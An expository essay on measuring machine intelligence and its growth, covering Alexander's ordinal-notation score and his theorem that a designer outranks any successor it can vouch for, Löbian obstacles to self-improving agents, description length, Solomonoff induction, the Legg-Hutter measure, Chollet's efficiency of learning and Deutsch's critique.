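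Alexander conjectures that each such jump requires more intelligence than the ones before it. He admits that the conjecture is informal, and it is open to doubt, because every jump in the table looks routine once someone has described it, and a programmer could automate them all. But no program can print all the notations and nothing else. Such a program would itself be a notation, so it would have to print itself, and its ordinal would then be larger than itself. Any fixed set of techniques therefore has a limit. This is a good reason to use ordinals as a scale, though it doesn't show that the jumps keep getting harder.

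### From notations to a score

An agent's score is the smallest ordinal above all the ordinals for which it knows a notation. The agent has to know that a program is a notation, not just write the program down. An agent that knows this only about the programs for 0, 1 and 2 scores 3. An agent that knows this about the program for every whole number scores ω. If it also recognizes the loop as a notation and can keep adding Print commands, it scores at least ω·2.

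Speed doesn't affect the score, since Alexander's agents already know everything that their theory implies.

To apply the measure to a real machine, Alexander imagines ordering it to state every fact it knows about notations, and about what other agents know of them, and then cutting it off from outside input. The score depends on what the machine would say if it continued forever. The score applies only at the moment of the experiment, because the machine might have learned more if it hadn't been cut off. Machines that would misbehave, for example by deliberately asserting that 1 = 0, get no score.

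Real numbers would cause the same trouble here as they do with Hibbard's predictors. Alexander describes a master agent that designs better and better agents forever but keeps them all less intelligent than itself. On the ordinal scale, these agents can score 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the master scores ω.

Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, compares a good measure to a ladder on which every agent has some rung it can't reach. His measure satisfies this condition because the score of any agent whose knowledge a program can list is a computable ordinal, and there is always a larger computable ordinal. Hibbard's measure does not satisfy it, because many predictors can reach every rung.

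### Turing's ordinal logics

The idea of strengthening a theory step by step through the ordinals is much older than Alexander's measure. In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent theory contains ordinary arithmetic and a program can list its axioms, the theory cannot prove some true statement of arithmetic. One such statement is that the theory is consistent. A logician can add this statement as an axiom, but the new theory cannot prove its own consistency either, so the process can continue.

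Turing, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), continued this process beyond infinitely many steps. From a logic L he obtained a more complete logic L₁, then L₂ and so on, and he combined everything these could prove into a logic L_ω. He then extended L_ω in the same way, which gave a logic for every computable ordinal. He asked whether every problem has a solution in one of these logics.

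The answer is yes for an important class of problems, those that ask whether all whole numbers have some property that a program can check. Turing showed that for every true statement of this kind, one of the logics at level ω + 1 proves it. In 1962, the logician Solomon Feferman extended the result to every true statement of arithmetic. At each step, he added the stronger claim that whatever the theory proves is true, instead of only that the theory is consistent.

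These results are less useful than they sound, because an ordinal has many notations, and the logic at a given level depends on which one the logician chooses. A notation can encode the answer to an unsolved problem. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can print the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, but test another even number before each one and print a copy of itself if it ever finds a number that is not the sum of two primes. This program is a notation for ω if the conjecture is true and is not a notation at all if it is false, so one has to know that the conjecture is true to know that the program is a notation. Turing's and Feferman's logics can prove so much because somebody has already picked the right notation.

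Irving John Good used the same material in a dispute about whether minds are machines. The philosopher John Lucas had argued in 1961 that minds are not machines, because a person can always see the truth of a Gödel statement that a given machine can't prove. Good replied in *Human and Machine Logic* (1967, reprinted 2003) that a second machine could also construct the statement and add it to the first machine's axioms. A program could repeat this and then combine the results into a system for ω, as Turing had done. The contest between person and machine therefore becomes one of counting through the ordinals, and Good believed that a well-written program could count as far as any human.

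He gave no proof of this, but he made the fair point that if someone can describe how to improve a given program, a programmer can presumably program the improvement too. He added that a universal computer needs only one binary digit of internal storage if its tape is long enough. Such a computer would be "intolerably slow", but he considered this irrelevant. Alexander says that a later note by Good, from 1969, foreshadowed his own measure.

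### Peano arithmetic and ε₀

Logicians who study proofs have long graded theories by ordinals. *The behavior of higher proof theory I* (Jeon, 2024) defines a theory's proof-theoretic ordinal as the least upper bound of the computable ordinals that the theory proves to be well-ordered. The best-known example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved it consistent by assuming that nobody can count down forever from ε₀. Peano arithmetic proves this for each smaller ordinal but not for ε₀, so its proof-theoretic ordinal is ε₀. An agent that knew only Peano arithmetic and the rule for notations would also score ε₀ on Alexander's measure.

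Proof theorists have also found that their ordinals don't reflect every improvement. As Jeon points out, Peano arithmetic keeps the ordinal ε₀ when one adds its own consistency as an axiom. The new theory is stronger, because Gödel proved that the old one can't derive this axiom. According to a result that goes back to Georg Kreisel, adding any true statement of arithmetic leaves the ordinal unchanged. Gödel also found that stronger theories can make some proofs far shorter.

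Whether Alexander's measure has the same blind spot depends on how much mathematics the agent knows. Suppose it knows the full definition of a notation and at least ACA₀, a modest theory of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Suppose also that learning C, a true consistency statement it doesn't know, would let it recognize some program p as a notation. Then it already knows that if C is true, p is a notation.

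One can use a standard technique for writing programs that refer to themselves to construct a program r that is a notation unless both C is true and r fits inside p. r fits inside p if one can match the programs that r prints, the programs that those print, and so on, with programs further down from p in the same arrangement. The agent can prove that r is a notation unless both conditions hold, and can then reason as follows.

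1. Suppose that r is not a notation. Then C is true and r fits inside p.
2. Since C is true, p is a notation.
3. Anything that fits inside a notation is a notation, so r is a notation after all.

The supposition contradicts itself, so the agent knows, without assuming C, that r is a notation. But C is true, so r can't fit inside p and must have the larger ordinal. The agent therefore already had credit for an ordinal above p's before it learned C, and learning C gives it new notations but no higher score.

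The same argument applies to any other true statement of arithmetic. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, an agent that learned this would recognize the program above as a notation, but only for ω, which it could already name.

The argument fails for agents that know very little. Alexander's definition allows an agent that knows no notations but knows that if C is true, then p is a notation. This agent scores 0 until it learns C, and then its score jumps above p's ordinal. So the definition alone does not imply the blind spot, but the blind spot affects any agent with a reasonable knowledge of mathematics, which is the kind the measure is meant for.

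### What the score does measure

A theory's proof-theoretic ordinal measures a real but specialized kind of strength. Jeon cites a theorem by James Walsh about theories that include ACA₀ and prove no false statements of the form "every set of whole numbers has property F", where F is a property that arithmetic can express. Logicians call these Π¹₁ statements (pronounced "pi-one-one"). One example is the claim that a given ordering is a well-ordering, which says that every nonempty set of positions has a first member. Walsh proved that, of two such theories, the one with the larger ordinal implies at least as many Π¹₁ statements, provided that both are given certain true statements, including all those of arithmetic, as extra axioms.

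Theories with the same ordinal score can also differ in ways that mathematicians care about. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a claim about how many real numbers there are. Adding the hypothesis to the axioms gives a theory that contradicts the one obtained by adding its negation, but both have the same ordinal. An agent that knows only truths can hold at most one of these theories, and the score doesn't show which.

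Alexander's measure depends only on what an agent knows about notations, so a discovery in physics or medicine doesn't directly affect it. The planetary machine would score no higher for moving from Kepler's laws to Newton's, as long as it used the same mathematics with both.

Alexander accepts much of this and does not claim to have found the one true measure of intelligence. He concedes that a machine could be good at solving problems but poor at ordinals, and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what he measures. An agent with a higher score does not necessarily know everything a lower-scoring agent knows.

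A single scale is easier to defend for mathematical theories than for intelligence in general. Logicians often compare theories by consistency strength, asking whether the consistency of one implies the consistency of the other. Jeon notes that some artificial theories can't be compared this way, but that natural theories, the ones mathematicians actually use, seem to line up in order from weaker to stronger. He suspects this is partly because logicians comparing natural theories usually establish a stronger relation, which matches the order of the theories' proof-theoretic ordinals.

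The measure is also impossible to compute. No program can list the notations, so no program can reliably check an agent's claims about them. To confirm that an agent deserves credit for an ordinal, a human tester has to know that the agent's program is a notation, and would then deserve credit for the same ordinal. Nobody can therefore verify by reasoning alone that a machine's score is higher than their own, and they would have to trust the machine to accept that it is.

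### Why a designer outranks a design it can vouch for

Alexander's main theorem, which has a short proof, is that if agent A knows agent B's code and knows that B is truthful, then A has a higher score than B.

1. Since A knows B's code, it can write a program P that prints every program that B would ever claim to be a notation.
2. Since A knows that B is truthful, it knows that everything P prints is a notation.
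3. By the rule for notations, P is then a notation as well, and A knows this.
4. P's ordinal is the smallest one above all the ordinals B has notations for, which is exactly B's score. A's score is above the ordinal of every notation it knows, so it is above B's score.

For example, suppose the only programs B knows to be notations are those for whole numbers, so B scores ω. Then P prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on. P is therefore a notation for ω, and A scores at least ω + 1.

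The second step requires A to know much more than that B is consistent. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, prove closely related results about theories. They rank one theory above another if it proves that all the other's Π¹₁ theorems are true. They show that there is no infinite descending chain of extensions of ACA₀ whose own Π¹₁ theorems are true. If the upper theory only has to prove that the lower one is consistent, infinite descending chains exist, even among theories that prove nothing false. Alexander is aware of such chains and replies that the theories in them use weaker languages than his agents understand.

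Pakhomov and Walsh also calculate how much each step of trust raises a theory's ordinal. ACA₀ has the ordinal ε₀. Adding the axiom that all its Π¹₁ theorems are true raises the ordinal to ε₁, the next solution of x = ω^x after ε₀. Another such step raises it to ε₂, and so on through the ordinals. Adding a consistency axiom does not raise the ordinal. So the score depends heavily on how much of another theory an agent is entitled to believe.

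### The argument against an intelligence explosion

Alexander applies the theorem to machines that design machines. If one machine designs another without help, it presumably knows the other's code. To make the new machine intelligent, it should also ensure that the machine believes no mathematical falsehoods. Under these assumptions, the theorem implies that the new machine has a lower score than its designer. A machine working alone therefore can't design even one successor that scores higher, so it can't start an intelligence explosion.

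A skeptic who rejects the measure still has to deal with a second conclusion. Since every descending sequence of ordinals ends, there can't be an endless line of machines in which each one knows the code and truthfulness of the next. Alexander compares this to the Knight-Darwin law in biology, under which no line of organisms can continue forever with a single parent in every generation.

The second conclusion is weaker than it looks, because an intelligence explosion needs far fewer generations than an endless line. The line must end because the scores are ordinals, but there is no limit on how many generations come before the end. If the first machine's score is ω, its successor's score can be any whole number, so the line may last a million generations or a trillion. Using the theorem to argue against an explosion that takes ten generations also requires accepting the score as a measure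 of intelligence.

The first conclusion holds even if the machine makes random choices. If it picks its successor's design at random from a list and knows that the result is truthful, it must know that every design on the list is truthful, so it outranks them all. The theorem also applies to a machine that rewrites itself, if we count the new version as a successor.

Collaboration creates an exception. Two machines can each write part of a third and keep their part secret. Neither knows the whole code, so the theorem doesn't prevent the third machine from outranking both. But if a single earlier machine designed both collaborators and could work out the code and truthfulness of whatever they would produce, it also outranks the machine they design together. Alexander suggests that researchers who want robust AI should create a variety of machines, while people who fear losing control might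 prefer to create only one.

The exception depends on secrecy, which is a little strange. If the collaborators showed each other their code and could verify all of it, each would again outrank the machine they had made. So the theorem allows for collaboration to produce better designs, but gives no reason to think it does. Creating a single machine would offer little protection, because the theorem allows that machine to produce a long line of dangerous successors with lower scores.

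Alexander allows a successor to be faster than its designer, perhaps too fast for the designer to simulate, and to do better in environments where time matters. He warns that a line of machines could seem to improve for some time, becoming faster and better at solving problems, while their knowledge declined. In the terms used for the planetary machine, a lone designer can produce any speed-up but not a higher-scoring extension of its theory that it also knows to be true.

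### Do real designers meet the conditions?

Engineers who train a neural network don't know that it is truthful. They can read its numerical weights, so in a sense they have its code, but they have no proof that everything it would ever say about mathematics is true, and language models do make false statements. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to these engineers, or to a machine that trained its successors in the same way. Alexander is right that designers should aim for truthfulness, but they can achieve it without being able to prove it.

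A teacher is in a similar position. Students often become better mathematicians than their teachers, and no teacher has a proof that a student will never believe a false theorem.

Another objection is that a successor keeps learning after its designer has finished. Alexander replies that at any moment the successor has made only finitely many observations, so one could give them to the designer and then compare the two. This protects the theorem but changes the question. An intelligence explosion requires later machines to be better than earlier ones were, and a successor that has learned something may well be better than its designer was at the time of building it, even if the designer could catch up by receiving the same information.

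The reply also assumes that the updated designer can still be sure that its successor believes only truths. In one of Alexander's own examples, an agent believes that ε₀ is an ordinal because it trusts the mathematics professor who said so. A designer that learns of this conversation loses that certainty unless it also knows that the professor is reliable.

Alexander points out that the designer doesn't have to run its successor, which could take far too much computation. The designer only has to write the program P, by pasting the successor's code into a general template, and reason about it. This shows how little the designer's higher score may mean in practice. The designer can name an ordinal above all those its successor will ever name, much as a child can win a contest for the largest number by saying "yours plus one", even though the successor may prove theorems that the designer would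 need a million years to find.

### Raising the score by trusting oneself

A machine can easily build a successor with the same score by copying itself. But it can't know both the copy's code and that the copy is truthful, because it would then have to score higher than itself. The underlying result, which the logician William Reinhardt proved in 1985, is that an idealized mechanical agent can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

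A machine can nevertheless build a successor with a stronger theory simply by adding an axiom. Suppose the machine's mathematics consists of ACA₀, and it gives its successor the same axioms plus the statement that every Π¹₁ theorem of ACA₀ is true. By Pakhomov and Walsh's calculation, this raises the ordinal from ε₀ to ε₁. The new axiom is true, and most mathematicians who accept ACA₀ would accept it too, but the machine has to adopt it without proof because it can't be derived from ACA₀. A lone machine can therefore raise its score, but only by trusting its theory further than it can justify using that theory. If the theory contains an error, the successor will inherit it.

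Researchers in AI have run into the same difficulty with machines that must prove a change is useful before making it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, starts with axioms that describe its hardware, software and goal, and what is known about its environment. *2006* (2007), a survey of the history of AI, explains that the machine searches systematically for pairs of a proof and a program, and rewrites itself with the program once it has proved that doing so would serve its goal better. It can rewrite any of its code, including its proof search. The abstract of *Gödel Machines* states that the design can remove even large constant slowdowns, "provided the utility of such speed-ups is provable at all".

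That condition matters most when the machine considers replacing its proof searcher. It may have to show that the changes the new searcher will approve later are good, although it can't yet know what they are. To show this from the fact that the new searcher will approve only what it has proved, the machine would also have to derive that whatever the searcher proves is true. A theory can't derive this about its own proofs. The machine may still find direct proofs that certain rewrites are useful, for example that a rewritten sorting routine gives the same results in less time. This suggests that a Gödel machine could more easily improve its derivations than its axioms.

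Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in 2013 with what they called tiling agents. LessWrong's *tiling agents* defines an agent as tiling if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in a theory T, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it needs to know that any action T proves safe really is safe.

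Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a theory T contains arithmetic and proves "if T proves S, then S", then T already proves S. By this theorem, the agent can have the principle it needs only if T already proves that every action is safe, which would make the principle useless. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, but that successor has to choose one with a still weaker theory, so the line declines much as in Alexander's theorem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle in some settings but did not consider the problem solved.

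An agent that trusts its successors too readily can fail in another way. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes a "procrastination paradox", in which an agent must press a button at some point, but it doesn't matter when. The agent concludes that its future self will press the button, so it waits. Its future self has the same theory and reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed. In the formal model, naive approaches either allow this mistake or prevent the agent from justifying even obviously safe rewrites.

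A more limited kind of trust may be easier to sustain. Jeon notes that a theory is consistent exactly when every statement it proves of the form "no number has property F" is true, where a program can check whether a number has F. "This program will never delete the file" is such a statement. To trust its successor's proofs of such statements, an agent only needs to know that the successor's theory is consistent. There are infinite descending chains of theories in which each proves the next consistent, so the ordinals don't force this line of trust to end. But the known chains consist of artificial theories, and nobody has shown that they would make useful designs.

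A more practical solution may be to stop requiring proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not affect agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would tile, but the paper sketches some basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected value. An agent that is 99 percent sure of its successor's truthfulness doesn't know it in Alexander's sense, so his theorem no longer stops the successor from having a higher score. But if each of a hundred generations has an independent 1 percent chance of introducing a mathematical falsehood, the chance that none does is only about 37 percent. To keep improving, such a line of machines would also need a way to discover its mistakes.

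## How is improvement measured when a theory is learned from evidence?

Alexander's measure applies only to agents that believe nothing false, but even Newton's laws turned out to be slightly wrong. A measure for theories learned from evidence must therefore work for theories that may be false. It should give a high score to a theory that fits the observations closely, but not to one that merely repeats them.

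### Counting bits

Imagine that someone wants to send a table of measurements to a colleague in as few bits as possible. She first sends a theory, and then whatever her colleague still needs to reconstruct the table exactly. The description length is the total,

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the theory H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data D with its help. The minimum description length principle, which Grünwald sets out in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, recommends the theory with the smallest total.

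Suppose the table contains 1,000 measurements, each taking 10 bits to write down in full. Theory A takes 200 bits to state and leaves 3 bits of error in each measurement. Theory B takes 260 bits to state and leaves 2 bits of error in each.

| What she sends | Theory | Remaining data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare table | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Theory A and its errors | 200 | 3,000 | 3,200 |
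| Theory B and its errors | 260 | 2,000 | 2,260 |
| A "theory" that lists every measurement | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

Moving from A to B is an improvement of 940 bits. A faster processor would encode the table sooner but would not change these numbers. The theory in the last row fits perfectly but saves no bits.

Errors take bits to record because a theory makes some measurements more probable than others, and a measurement with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to send. Three bits under A correspond to a probability of 1/8, and two bits under B to 1/4. So B makes each measurement twice as probable as A does, and the whole table 2^1000 times as probable. If we start by halving a theory's probability for every bit it takes to state, A is 2^60 times as probable as B before the measurements, and B is 2^940 times as probable as A after them. Comparing theories by their total bits is therefore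 equivalent to using Bayes' rule with a prior that favors short theories.

The result depends on how much evidence there is. B takes 60 more bits to state and saves one bit per measurement, so it is the better theory only when there are more than 60 measurements. With 50, A takes 350 bits in total and B takes 360. With 10,000, the improvement would be 9,940 bits. Comparing bits saved on one table with bits saved on another therefore makes no sense.

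This measure handles corrections well. Withdrawing a false prediction shrinks the deductive closure but also removes the errors the prediction caused. If Kepler's constant gives the wrong period for Jupiter, the machine may save bits by dropping the constant and recording when Jupiter completes each orbit. Lemmas get no credit, because the receiver could derive them from the theory.

But the measure depends on the sender and receiver being able to derive whatever the theory implies. A receiver who had Newton's laws but couldn't do the months of calculation for Halley's comet would have needed the message to include the date of its return. A faster processor therefore leaves the totals unchanged only if the slower one could also finish the calculation.

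### Who decides how long a theory is?

The 260 bits for theory B depend on the code she writes it in. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) points out that there is considerable freedom in choosing a code, and that for a neural network this choice determines which weight settings count as simple. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) adds that one has to round the weights to some precision, which also affects the balance between the two terms. Each extra decimal digit of a constant lengthens the theory by about 3.3 bits, so it is worth including only if it shortens the encoded data by more than that.

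A simple code can give absurd results for a large network. A million weights at 16 bits each take 16 million bits, far more than our table, even if the network predicts the measurements very well. The 2026 paper describes the prequential code, which avoids sending the weights. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first measurement using the network's current prediction, both networks train on that measurement, and the process repeats to the end of the table. Early measurements take many bits and later ones take fewer. The total is lowest for a system that learns good predictions from few examples, so this code measures both learning and the resulting theory.

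The natural way to avoid choosing a special code is to write everything as a computer program. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This length depends on the programming language (formally, the reference machine that runs the programs), but only up to a constant. If a 100-bit program can translate either of two languages into the other, the shortest descriptions in them differ by at most 100 bits. Changing languages could then alter a 940-bit improvement by at most 200 bits, so B would still be better, but a 50-bit improvement could become a loss.

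No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers usually can't show that a description is the shortest possible. They can still show that one description is shorter than another.

Compression can still serve as a practical test. Matt Mahoney proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, with a test of how well the machine compresses text. According to *Universal Intelligence*, the best compression programs in 2007 needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people, who can use general knowledge and the logic of an argument, needed about 1. The gap roughly indicated how much the programs' models of language and the world were missing. Legg and Hutter mention the objection that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI.

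### Solomonoff induction

A learner that keeps only the theory with the shortest description throws away information, because slightly longer theories may also fit the data. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed keeping every theory that fits, a method that AIXI later adopted. His predictor combines the predictions of all the programs that fit the data so far, weighting a program of length l by 2^(−l).

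Legg and Hutter illustrate the preference for short programs with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 next, which follows from the formula 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. Both formulas fit the data, but the second gets a much lower weight because it takes longer to write.

A simplified version shows why the method works. Suppose a 260-bit program generates a sequence of 0s and 1s, and the predictor always chooses the bit with more total weight behind it among the surviving programs. The weights sum to at most 1. Every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, but the correct program always survives with its weight of 2^(−260). The predictor can therefore make at most 260 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

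Solomonoff's method has a similar guarantee. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that for any sequence a program can generate, the number of errors is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, and that changing the reference machine changes this number only by a constant. The guarantee is about evidence and doesn't limit the time the predictor needs. No computer can run the method exactly, since it would have to know which programs will ever produce another digit.

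### Compression progress

Description length measures the quality of a theory at one moment, so one way to measure growth is to track how far the description length falls over time. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, Schmidhuber (2007) proposed using this fall to reward a learning machine for any action that helped it compress its growing record of observations better than before. He suggested that an unusually large breakthrough in compression deserves the name "discovery".

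In our example, the machine earns 940 bits when it moves from theory A to theory B, and nothing while it keeps using B. It also earns nothing from a record of coin tosses, since we can't expect any theory to shorten one. The reward therefore draws the machine toward data with a pattern it can still learn, and away from noise and data it already understands. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) thought the same drive motivates infants, artists and pure mathematicians.

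He defines progress for an observer with limited computing power, unlike Solomonoff's ideal observer, which has unlimited power and would notice every pattern at once. A limited observer may have to derive a lemma before it can see that two columns of a table are related. The lemma then shortens its description of the table, so deriving it can count as progress. Processor speed matters too. If one machine finds theory B in a day and another needs a week, both save 940 bits, but the first saves them seven times as fast.

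A machine with a poor theory also has more room for progress. One that goes from 9,000 bits to 3,200 improves by 5,800 bits and still has a worse theory than a machine that has been at 2,260 all along. The rate of improvement can help decide what a machine should study next, but it can't replace the quality of the theory as a basis for comparing two machines.

### The Legg-Hutter formula

A good predictor may still be bad at getting anything done. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measures what an agent achieves:

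Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and the sum includes every environment whose probabilities a program can compute.

Simple environments count for much more than complex ones. A 5-bit environment has a weight of 1/32, and a 15-bit one has a weight of 1/32,768. Raising the reward by 0.1 in the 5-bit environment therefore adds about a hundred times as much to an agent's score as going from complete failure to complete success in the 15-bit one. For this reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which could do only one fairly complicated thing.

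Better theories and further derivation can both raise this score, as some of their simple agents illustrate. One agent keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action. This table is useless in an environment that rewards the agent for doing the opposite of its last action. A second agent records the last two steps instead of one, so it can learn to alternate. This is an improvement in theory because its model can express a pattern that the first agent's couldn't.

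A third agent keeps the same table as the second but looks one step further ahead. Legg and Hutter put it in a playground, where it can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward or climb for no reward. Sliding down then gives sixteen times the reward of resting for a turn. The second agent stays at the bottom, apart from an occasional random climb. The third works out that climbing is worthwhile, so it has derived more from the same kind of model. The formula adds up the rewards and doesn't show which kind of improvement produced them.

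Legg and Hutter deliberately leave how much computation an agent uses out of the formula. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. An agent that needs more data to learn does score lower, because it misses rewards while it is learning.

### What the reference machine can do to the score

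Legg and Hutter admitted that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter later showed that the effect can be large.

In one possible environment, an agent gets the maximum reward forever if its first move is to press the left button, and nothing if it presses the right one. Some reference machines give this environment 99.9 percent of the total weight. Any agent that starts with the left button then scores above 0.999, even if it is otherwise useless. An agent that starts with the right button scores below 0.001, and this might include AIXI when it is designed for a more ordinary machine.

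Leike and Hutter prove a more general result. For any strategy that a program can carry out, including doing nothing at all, some reference machine gives it a score very close to the maximum. That machine gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the strategy, but permanently cuts off all rewards once it deviates. An AIXI that starts with these weights follows the strategy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It therefore never learns that deviating would not have ended its rewards.

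A predictor can't get stuck in this way, because it receives the next digit whether its guess was right or wrong. Bad starting weights add only a limited number of mistakes. An agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad assumption can keep it from ever collecting evidence against that assumption.

Nobody would choose such a machine by accident, and Leike and Hutter call their examples unnatural. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One could require a short program for translating between it and some standard machine, but then the choice of the standard matters. The requirement also might not exclude many distorted machines. Suppose the agent should deviate from its prescribed strategy only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward. The distorted machine that produces this agent needs just ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's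 programs. Translating in the other direction takes more bits for a complicated strategy, but few for one as simple as "do nothing". Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

Test designers can reduce the problem by choosing questions carefully. In José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, which *Universal Intelligence* describes, people or machines continue sequences such as a, d, g, j. The test includes only sequences with one explanation much simpler than all the others, so a modest change of reference machine doesn't change the right answer.

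### Chollet's efficiency of learning

Suppose engineers program Newton's laws into one machine, while another works out Kepler's laws from astronomical records. The first has the better theory and the shorter description of the data. Many people would still call the second more intelligent, because it found its theory itself. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, bases his definition on this intuition. He distinguishes skill, which belongs to the program a system produces for a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently the system acquires such skill.

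For each task, his formula has roughly the form

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

He averages this over the possible courses of training that lead to sufficient skill, multiplies it by the value of the task, and averages again over all tasks. He measures the three quantities other than skill with Kolmogorov complexity:

- Priors are the part of the shortest adequate solution that the system already contained before training.
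- Experience is the relevant new information that it receives during training. Repetition and noise don't count.
- Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution that is still missing when one has the original system and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training.

If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, the one that needs half as much prior knowledge and experience in total gets twice the score. A system whose engineers built in the solution scores almost zero, because it has no generalization left to do.

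Chollet's third quantity leads him to object to compression. He imagines a system that sees two labeled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). One of the shortest rules that fit them is "true if the number is above zero". The rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labeled true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels it correctly. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future requires keeping information that was useless in the past, and that a system that looks only for the simplest fit will not be ready.

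The example shows that the shortest rule can be wrong, but not that the longer program is generally better. If the label of −0.1 had been false, the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong. The objection applies to a learner that commits to a single shortest theory and discards its data. It applies less to Solomonoff's method, which keeps longer programs but gives them smaller weights.

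Chollet's definition leaves out speed. He lists efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions, but considers information the most useful thing to measure for now. He accepts that the result also depends on which tasks the tester includes and how much value she gives to each. He disagrees with Legg and Hutter's attempt to put every possible agent on one scale, and argues that human tasks are the only range we can assess meaningfully. He attempted to apply his definition in the ARC puzzles, in which a test-taker has to infer a rule from about three examples. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it.

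The doubt seems reasonable. A mathematician who spends ten years deriving a result from familiar axioms gets almost no new information about the world, and Chollet did not design his formula to assess that kind of achievement.

### Theories as guesses

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea that anyone derives theories from data, whether quickly or slowly. In *The Reach of Explanations*, the opening chapter of his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists guess their theories and then criticize and test them. Experience helps them choose between guesses, but it can't be the source of the guesses, because deduction from observations leads only to conclusions about those observations. For example, careful observers watched the stars move across the sky for thousands of years, and most of them believed the stars were lights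 in a hollow sphere.

Deutsch also denies that any principle of induction fills the gap. Before 2000, he had seen thousands of calendars whose year began with 19, and never one that began with 20. He still expected the 19 to change to 20 at midnight on December 31, 1999, because he knew how calendars work. If he had assumed that the future would resemble the past, he would have expected another year beginning with 19.

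Solomonoff's method holds up fairly well against this part of the criticism. Its list of programs is fixed before any data arrive, and the data only eliminate programs, which is a mechanical version of guessing and testing. It would probably handle the calendar too, because a program that counts years and prints the number is simpler than one that counts normally but never changes the first two digits. The method assumes only that some fairly short program produces both past and future data, and such a program can produce things nobody has seen before.

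Deutsch anticipates something like this answer. He says it is empty to claim that the future resembles the past in obeying the same laws, because every proposed law, true or false, implies such a resemblance. Solomonoff's weights make the claim more definite by specifying which laws to expect first. But the weights depend on the reference machine, and we cannot determine from observation which machine to use. The choice of machine is therefore still an assumption that nobody has derived from experience. Deutsch makes the stronger claim that no reliable method can show a theory to be even probable.

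But he needs some way to choose between guesses that have survived the same tests. His criterion is that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil its account of the facts. This is close to description length, because a detail that could just as well be different adds bits to the description and saves none.

### Prediction and explanation

The larger disagreement is about what a theory is for. Deutsch says that science is mostly about what exists and how it behaves, and that predictions about our observations are only a consequence. Astrophysics, for example, is about stars, and nobody will ever observe most of their history. If he is right, measuring only how well a theory predicts or compresses observations would miss its main content.

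A sphere of stars that turns around the Earth once a day gives the same star positions as an Earth that turns the other way. If both theories are tested on a record of where the stars appeared on a thousand nights, their errors take exactly the same number of bits to encode. The two theories are also about equally long. Replacing the sphere with the turning Earth was one of the great discoveries in science, but it hardly reduces the total number of bits.

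Legg and Hutter answer a similar objection, that a machine might score well without understanding anything. They reply that their formula already includes any well-defined situation where understanding affects performance, and that they don't see why understanding should matter if it never affects performance. They treat creativity the same way, and expect it to affect performance considerably.

Someone who knows that the Earth turns can work out that an astronaut in orbit may see a sunrise every ninety minutes, which nobody could have found in the record of the stars. The explanation makes a measurable difference only in situations outside the data, so a test that includes such situations can detect it, but the description length of past observations cannot. Later experiments use the same idea to test whether networks trained to predict motion recover the underlying physical laws. Deutsch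 could still say that an explanation would be worth having even if it changed no predictions. No test of performance can settle that, because he would be valuing something other than performance.

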